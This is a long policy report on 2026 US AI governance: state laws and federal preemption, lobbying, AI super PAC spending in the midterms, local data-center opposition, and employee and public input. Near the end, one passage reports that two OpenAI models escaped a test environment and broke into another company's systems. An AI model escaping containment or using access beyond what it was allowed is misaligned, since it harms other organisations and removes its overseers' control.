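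New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, whom an industry-funded super PAC later opposed in a congressional primary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million. Trade groups had wanted a veto, but the similarity between the two states' laws makes it less costly for companies to comply with both.

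Connecticut's SB 5 regulates AI in employment, consumer services and products for young people. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed it at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. Lamont signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

Companies did better in Colorado. A 2024 act there aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably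 helped bring about the change, but they can't have been the only cause, because Polis had doubts about the 2024 act when he signed it and the legislature had delayed it before the lawsuits.

The White House also intervened directly in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

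| Measure | What most firms or trade groups wanted | What they had by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, July 2025 | Ten years without state AI laws | Nothing; the Senate voted 99 to 1 against |
| Defense bill, December 2025 | Preemption | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365 | Relief from state laws | Lawsuits and funding threats against states |
| White House framework, March 2026 | A light national standard | Most of it, as a recommendation |
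| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Preemption with modest duties | A three-year freeze on offer, with audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Preemption with modest duties | Preemption in three areas on offer, with heavier duties |
| Trahan's change, November 2026 | One national rule | A floor, with stronger state laws intact |
| California SB 53 | No new duties, or credit for other commitments | A lighter law than the 2024 bill |
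| New York RAISE Act | A veto | A law with lower penalties, close to California's |
| Connecticut SB 5 | A veto | The law |
| Colorado's 2024 act | No act, or a weaker one | A weaker one |

The industry failed to get the federal law it wanted, even though the president was on its side and his party controlled Congress until the midterms. This is evidence against the view that Congress does whatever technology companies ask. The companies did better where a governor or the White House could act alone, and when they wanted to weaken a rule rather than abolish it.

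They also had unusual influence over the agenda. They lost 99 to 1 in the Senate, yet the president took up their cause five months later. Preemption has since become part of nearly every serious federal proposal on AI safety, so people who wanted a safety law have had to spend much of their effort arguing about state law. Meanwhile, 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites.

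### One national rule or fifty

A company trains a frontier model once and then offers it everywhere. If California regulates the training, people in Ohio get a model shaped by California's rule even though they cannot vote there. This is probably the best argument for preemption, and it applies more to rules on building models than to rules on using them. The June draft made roughly the same distinction.

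The industry's other main argument is the cost of compliance. At a December debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, described online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use for it. He warned that small businesses would suffer most and that some might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his view that preemption is only a means to a consistent national standard.

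CCIA has estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the economic growth it expects faster AI adoption to bring, and that forecast depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, and many of those would not affect a typical developer.

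Critics reply that Congress has not offered an adequate replacement for the state laws it would remove. Fiefia, who took part in the same debate, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep state authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. Even a three-year freeze worries him because AI changes so fast. Butler accepts the case for consistency but thinks Congress should achieve it by matching the strongest state protections. He also sees no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing state laws.

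Trahan's floor would meet some of the industry's concerns, depending on how state laws differ. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours. A company could satisfy both by reporting everything within 72 hours. But it couldn't satisfy both laws if one state required it to keep records that another required it to delete. Under a floor, someone would also have to decide whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. A state might require fewer audits than the federal government but make their results public, and lawyers could argue for years about which law protects people more.

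### Companies that ask for regulation

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, two months after more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the government to support tools for pacing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed his call. That month, according to AP, Altman, Amodei, Musk and other technology executives also signed an accord with Trump that relied mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits.

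Amodei went further in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Officials could block training or release. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Anthropic already has a 14-day wait of this kind, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

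Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, called them "regulatory capture", an accusation he had also made against Anthropic in October 2025. In August 2026 he attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for an oversight body that would test models before release. He compared the body to a motor vehicle office where companies would wait in line while China moved ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

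Regulatory capture happens when an industry obtains rules or regulators that serve its interests at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, argued that established companies often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sacks's comparison to a motor vehicle office is mostly a different complaint, about delay. A long wait would hurt Anthropic too, and a rule can be slow and harmful without benefiting the company that asked for it.

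The FRONTIER Act fits Stigler's account poorly. A startup that had never trained a model above the computing threshold would have no obligations under it, and a developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need a licensed verification organization. The largest companies would bear the heaviest burden. A rule that slows everyone can still protect the leaders, because the companies behind them have less chance to catch up. It is harder to judge whether a limit on using AI to build AI would protect the leaders, since the company with the best model would gain the most from using it that way and so would give up the most.

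The choice of regulators is a more serious problem. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, predicts that outside evaluators would come from a network tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage. Few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked for AI companies or taken their money. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to prove their independence and federal auditors to report on it each year. But developers would choose their own verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient in order to keep clients. The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits if a catastrophe followed.

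Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks has asked why companies that want to slow down need Washington's permission. They don't need it, and Anthropic says it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. That is an ordinary reason to want a law, though a company may also hope to profit from the law. Amodei's motives would matter less if legislators could get advice on frontier models from people with no stake in them.

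### Lobbying totals and a comparison with Europe

American companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending on it every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. More than 640 companies lobbied on AI in 2024, up about 41 percent from 458 in 2023. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) is the source for the 2024 count, but it misstates the increase as 141 percent.

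These totals are a poor measure of influence. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on taxes and children's safety, and the reports do not divide the money by issue. They also leave out state lobbying, advertising, super PACs and most of the influence a chief executive may gain from dinner with the president. Trade groups such as CCIA file separately. Companies may spend more when they are losing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes spent money on opposite sides. The letter against Utah's bill came from the White House, so no company's total includes it.

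Companies won a longer reprieve from AI rules in the European Union, where corporate donors matter much less, than they won from Congress. Under the EU's AI Act, rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused within days, but in November it proposed postponing most of these rules to December 2027. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on that date in May 2026, giving the companies 16 of the 24 months they had asked for. American technology companies and the Trump administration had also pressed for lighter rules. Lobbying was only part of the reason for the delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The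 Commission kept the duties for general-purpose models that had applied since August 2025.

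## AI money in the 2026 US elections

While Congress argued over preemption, two networks of super PACs tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress. AI investors and executives fund Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws. Anthropic and some of its staff are major backers of Public First, which wants stricter oversight, so the contest was partly within the AI industry. Because super PACs have to name their donors, it also shows how some of the superrich, whom opinion surveys rarely reach, spent their money.

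### The two networks

Four people gave almost all the money raised by Leading the Future's main committee. The committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), a page in a campaign finance tracker. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

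The network has said it raised $125 million in 2025. But Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), the main committee's report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), shows receipts of only $50.3 million that year. The rest was probably pledges and money for other parts of the network, which include Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

The main committee funds Think Big, which spends on Democratic primaries and candidates, and American Mission, which does the same for Republicans. Citation Needed's tracker page *Leading the Future* traces this structure to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that supported friendly candidates in both parties in 2024 and attacked some critics. The two groups share a strategist. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the ads would also use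 a tactic that worked for Fairshake by discussing whatever appealed to voters, such as immigration or the economy, even if they never mentioned AI.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Carson also campaigned against the Great American AI Act. Anthropic has given $40 million to the group's nonprofit, Public First Action (Libnanews, *Democratic primacy of 2028*, 2026). That is half of what the nonprofit has raised, according to Scripps News (2026).

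Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but a large gift for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) shows that Public First Action supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that the network's Democratic super PAC had raised by the end of September. Public First Action does not have to disclose where that money came from. Some Anthropic staff gave openly, including Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to the network's main super PAC, and five other employees, who gave more than $2 million between them.

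### What the totals count

After the election, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's spending at at least $54 million and Public First's at more than $63 million. Public First itself provided the second figure.

In FEC records of independent expenditures, the order is reversed, and Leading the Future is ahead of Public First. Independent expenditures are sums spent for or against a named federal candidate without coordinating with a campaign. By November 22, Citation Needed had counted $37.3 million of these by Leading the Future. Public First's total is about $26 million, which combines the $18.5 million its Democratic arm had spent by December 1 with the $7.4 million that Citation Needed's *Public First* gave for its Republican arm in October.

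The larger totals probably include staff, issue advertising, and state races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida. Adding up what each committee paid out would count some money twice. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million by October 14, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then spent it.

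| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in federal races | $37.3 million | About $26 million |
| Largest single race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Other AI groups were also active. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million spent by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

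### A primary in Manhattan

Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. He ran for an open, safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan, so the June Democratic primary decided the race. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Transformer counts $15.03 million in spending by Public First's Democratic arm supporting him, while Citation Needed counted $13.2 million in October. The primary had taken place four months earlier, so the difference must come from the trackers' methods or from late and amended reports.

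Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a colleague in the state Assembly, by about 39 to 35 percent with most of the vote counted. Lasher's advantages included endorsements from the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and $10 million in spending by a super PAC that Bloomberg backed (HR NEWS, 2026).

Bores, who wrote an AI law, lost his race after $8 million was spent on attacking him and $15 million on supporting him. It is unclear whether the attacks caused his defeat. They may have lost Bores the four points he needed, but they may also have won him votes by letting him run as the candidate whom AI billionaires feared, as many observers thought at the time. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and supported regulation.

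The campaign had mixed results as a warning to other politicians. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. In November, two other politicians who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won House seats with Public First's help.

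### A Senate seat in South Carolina

In mid-October 2026, Building the Future, a new committee in the same network as American Mission, began running ads to help candidates who favored data centers. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows that the committee supported only one candidate, Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, with $2.51 million. American Mission was already supporting her. Her seat looked less and less safe in the last weeks of the campaign, even though Trump had won there by 18 points in 2024 and the state had not had a Democratic senator for more than two decades.

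The network's reported spending for Graham is $4.1 million in the Bloomberg story, $4.8 million in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and $5.2 million in Citation Needed's tracker. The tracker's count is the most recent and probably includes expenditures reported after the others were compiled. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, one of the biggest surprises of the election.

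Graham's defeat is weak evidence for Carson's conclusion that supporting data centers cannot help a candidate, though the conclusion may be true. Voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats that night. Republicans lost in many places where AI groups had spent nothing. Most of the network's spending on Graham also came in the final weeks, when her seat already looked at risk, and donors who back endangered candidates will often lose even if their money helps.

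### Why 41 out of 48 means little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time and Public First's 59 percent, but these rates don't show whether the groups' ads changed any votes, because a group can support candidates who were already likely to win. For example, a group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance should expect 42 winners even if its ads change no votes, which is one more than Leading the Future had.

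Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were safe choices. In May, Fox News (2026) reported that the network was supporting Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma in their Republican Senate primaries. Trump had endorsed all three, and Letlow and Hern were already the front-runners. Public First's Republican arm also backed Hern, spending $808,000.

In the general election, the two networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Florida's 25th District was a partial exception. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer there, while Leading the Future had spent about $310,000 supporting the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in his primary. Moskowitz won, but it was such a good year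 for Democrats that his victory is weak evidence about the effect of either network's ads.

A fair test has to estimate how each candidate would have done without the money, which a count of winners doesn't do. The best way is to choose at random which towns or households see the ads and compare how they vote. Failing that, researchers can compare similar races that differ mainly in spending, or compare results with forecasts made before the money arrived.

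### What campaign money does to votes

In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), the economist Steven Levitt compared House elections from 1972 to 1990 in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Because the candidates' looks, talent and local reputation would be much the same each time, he could relate the change in their spending to the change in their votes. An extra $100,000 (about $250,000 today) gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point. At that rate, another $1 million in today's money would add little more than one point, which matters only in a close race.

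Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for reelection as governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when its television ads started in different media markets and how heavily they ran. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that the ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but that most of the effect was gone within a week or two.

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that mail, phone calls and canvassing had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. The paper also found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. It had much less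 evidence on television ads.

These results support Leading the Future's emphasis on primaries. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the network spent $27.4 million on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI. Spending $8 million could matter in a race like Bores's primary, but $5 million probably could not in one like Graham's, especially so late.

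Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees, about six times what all the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races. Only 2 of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to the Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), which draws on December's FEC filings. His super PAC spent a total of $640,000 on those two winners, while at least $215 million of his money supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who received just under 43 percent of the vote. This doesn't show that small sums work better than large ones, because Paxton needed far more help than the winners, ran in a terrible year for his party, and faced an opponent whose campaign outspent Paxton's.

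Musk has since said he would probably spend less if he could do it again. He owns an AI company, but he also has rocket and car businesses and many political opinions to promote, so his spending can't be treated as an attempt to win particular AI rules.

Rich donors seem to have done better on a ballot measure. California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth to pay for health care. Opponents, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin, raised more than $375 million and outspent supporters by 250 to 1, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. On election night the measure was heading for defeat. That fits Kalla and Broockman's finding about ballot measures, though many voters might have rejected the tax even without the spending.

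### Paying for a meeting

If ads rarely change general elections, spending on politicians who are going to win anyway makes more sense as a way to gain access to them than as a way to help them win.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment testing whether donors get more access. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, emailed 191 congressional offices asking them to meet local members of the group who had donated to political campaigns. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The emails were otherwise the same, so a difference in the replies had to come from that description.

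When the guests were merely constituents, 2.4 percent of offices provided a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 percent when they were donors. Counting meetings with the next rank of senior staff as well, the figures were 5.5 and 18.8 percent. The first comparison is based on only about 3 offices against 8, so the size of the donors' advantage is uncertain. Most offices sent someone junior or nobody, even when the guests were donors.

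The experiment shows that donors get access, but it did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler and colleagues, compared companies whose favored candidates had barely won with companies whose candidates had barely lost. If politicians repaid their donors, the first group should have gained in market value, but the paper found no evidence that it did. However, it studied contributions made directly to candidates, which the law limits to a few thousand dollars. A member of Congress might pay more attention to a network that has just spent $1 million on her primary and could spend as much against her next time.

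The effects of large gifts may be easier to see in the presidency. In September 2025, Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, nearly a quarter of what it raised in the second half of that year. He said he wanted to support American innovation and "constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector" (Schouten, 2026, *Trump’s super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*). Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws three months after the gift, but he had already called for a single federal standard in July 2025, so the gift cannot have given him the idea. It may have made him more eager, or made it easier for Brockman to discuss the details with him. MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in 2026 up to November 23 (MAGA Inc., 2026, *FEC Form 3X*), several times what either AI network spent.

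### What voters thought of AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Opinion had been fairly negative for months. In a Fox News poll in the spring, 56 percent of voters thought AI was bad for job creation and 21 percent thought it was good. Asked about their own lives, 30 percent said AI hurt and 26 percent said it helped. In a Pew survey that the Los Angeles Times cited in February, 58 percent of adults feared the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

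An exit poll about AI's effects does not show that AI decided many votes. HR NEWS points out that voters still rank AI well below other issues. A voter who dislikes AI may still choose a Republican because of taxes or a Democrat because of the war. But public opinion can frighten politicians before it changes elections. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear opposing voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money.

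### Did the spending set the agenda?

Some people who follow campaign finance think the money changes what legislators are willing to propose, so counting wins and losses is the wrong way to measure its effect. In September, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working" and would bring results once the new Congress convened.

The timing is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025, a month after the Senate voted on the ten-year moratorium. Its spending may have helped keep preemption on the agenda, but lobbyists and Republican leaders had already put it there.

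The network's favored candidates have not all adopted its position, either. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom it supported with almost $600,000, stressed the need to preserve American innovation in federal legislation. But Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who benefited from $1.1 million, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids." Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after the network spent $2 million on him. Jay Obernolte, another beneficiary, wants to limit state laws, but the network chose him because he was already an ally.

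The attack on Bores affected the agenda in a way its backers cannot have wanted. It drew far more attention to AI regulation than a House primary normally would, and it brought $15 million from the other side. Sledge argues that public hostility then drove the networks away from contested races. Their preference for primaries also explains part of the drop. By October, even Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

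The money could still discourage legislators from introducing bills. If a legislator holds back because she fears becoming a target like Bores, her decision leaves no record, which is the problem Bachrach and Baratz raised about studies of open disputes. A better test would compare members of Congress who had similar records on AI before 2026, where the networks then helped or threatened some and left others alone. If the money influences legislators, the two groups should sponsor different AI bills or vote differently on them. Nobody can make that comparison until the new Congress has been at work for a while.

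Access to senators will probably be most useful for blocking bills. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." Democrats have 56 senators, so they need at least four Republicans to pass most bills. A network with allies in both parties has a good chance of stopping a strict safety law. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws, which needs the same 60 votes. Public First needs only enough allies to block that override.

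## Residents, workers and public panels as influences on AI policy

Few people can afford to fund a super PAC, but residents can influence whether a data center gets built. Companies usually need a local government's permission to build one, and residents can speak at government meetings and vote officials out. In 2025 and 2026, residents used that power to stop dozens of projects. Employees of AI companies and members of public panels have no such power over AI policy, so they have had to persuade the people who do.

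### How many data centers opponents stopped

The most quoted figures on data center projects that local opposition blocked or delayed come from Data Center Watch, a project of the firm 10a Labs. Lichtenberg's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025. The figures for the first half of 2026 are in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

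Other counts include only projects that ended. Heatmap, a news outlet that also sells data on local opposition, published its 2025 count in *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* and a dollar total for 2026 in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a third count, by Relae.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
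|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | Not given |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

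The counts differ a lot. Heatmap's total for the third quarter of 2026 is about $130 billion, twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even this figure is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

Other problems make the totals too high. Exponent (2025) noted that Data Center Watch's first report counted projects delayed by permits or regulatory changes, and some that developers had withdrawn and proposed again nearby. Companies also announce far more data centers than they build, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which tracks construction with satellite images. Canceling a $10 billion proposal therefore doesn't always reduce construction by $10 billion. Still, all three counts show that opponents stopped much more in 2026 than in 2025.

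### Zoning, hearings, moratoria and ballots

Local governments formally refused seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Local boards can often refuse because developers want to build data centers on farmland, which the boards must first rezone.

A local government's refusal to allow a data center may not last. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of 2,200 people, voted 4 to 1 against rezoning 575 acres for one. The developer, Related Digital, sued two days later. It argued that the township's zoning was exclusionary because the rules had a category for data centers but assigned no land to it. The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win, and the landowners were preparing to claim damages. In October the board voted 4 to 1 to settle. According to Inside Climate News' *Data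 Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*, the company agreed to build on only 250 acres, to pay at least $1.6 million a year to the township and $8 million a year to local schools, and to make one-time gifts of $14 million.

Opponents also turned to the state's utility regulator, which scheduled an online session about the project (Michigan Public, 2025). Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, argued that the utility had redacted its power contracts so heavily that they did not prove it would protect other customers from higher rates, as it had promised. Construction continued despite the dispute and was well underway by April, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

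The township could not keep the project out, but it still had some influence over its tax terms. Oracle, which will use the data center with OpenAI, wanted a 50 percent cut in property taxes for 12 years, based on a value of $43 billion. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that the township instead based the cut on the $4.8 billion value mentioned in the settlement, which made the cut much smaller.

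More than 100 local governments had adopted bans or other restrictions on data centers by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Temporary bans, called moratoriums, are usually meant to give officials time to write rules. Some governments acted before any developer had applied. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, banned data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, observes that companies find local restrictions harder to fight than a state law because they have to lobby hundreds of local governments.

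Governors have mostly been more cautious. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause for data centers that use more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul then ordered her own pause, but only for data centers using at least 50 megawatts, as ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers* reports. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped data center projects from connecting to the state's main grid until officials had audited them all.

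On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts go as high as 47. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

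Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an activist group cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). They would still have spent more if that estimate were several times too high, yet they lost almost everywhere. On California's proposed billionaire tax, the side with more money was ahead on election night. The difference fits Downs's argument about the effort it takes voters to become informed, since they notice a higher electricity bill without advertisements.

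These victories mostly affect future projects. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) predicts that Ohio projects with permits will go ahead. Cleanview found 58 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction nationwide, almost as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. After a record second quarter in 2026, new construction fell 28 percent in the third, but October was the second-busiest month ever.

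A company refused in one county can also try another, so a local veto may change where a data center goes without reducing the number built. Moving will be harder if whole states impose pauses. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised one, and Cleanview estimates that these states hold 41 percent of planned capacity. Restrictions can also help owners of existing data centers, who face less competition and can charge higher rents.

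### What AI company employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of several rival companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. They explained that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

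The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they didn't want a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised this choice because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how soon a slowdown might be necessary. It also made the letter easier for employers to accept.

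A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Then, in September, Amodei called for slower development and technology executives reached an agreement with Trump. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. These requirements are close to the signers' main concern, but Congress has not passed the revision.

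It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. A week before the letter came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He might well have supported slower development without hearing from his staff. But the letter did show politicians that the concern was common inside rival companies, which one chief executive's statement could not have shown.

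The signers are not typical workers. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon to be billionaires or "decamillionaires", people with at least $10 million. Most signers had no seat on a board, and 267 on the first day's list withheld their names, perhaps because they feared trouble at work. But even junior researchers have skills that companies compete for. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, which it did within days. Warehouse workers who object to the software that monitors them have much less bargaining power.

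Employees' influence is easier to judge when they want something their employer does not than when their boss signs the same letter. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, though it said the agreement kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The OpenAI employees who protested against Greg Brockman's second $25 million gift had a clearer success.

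### Panels of the public

Companies and governments have also asked people with no special connection to AI what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. About 1,000 Americans, recruited to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, proposed 1,127 principles online and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

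The organizers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept the statements with broad support across groups of voters who otherwise disagreed, and rewrote them in a form suitable for training. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

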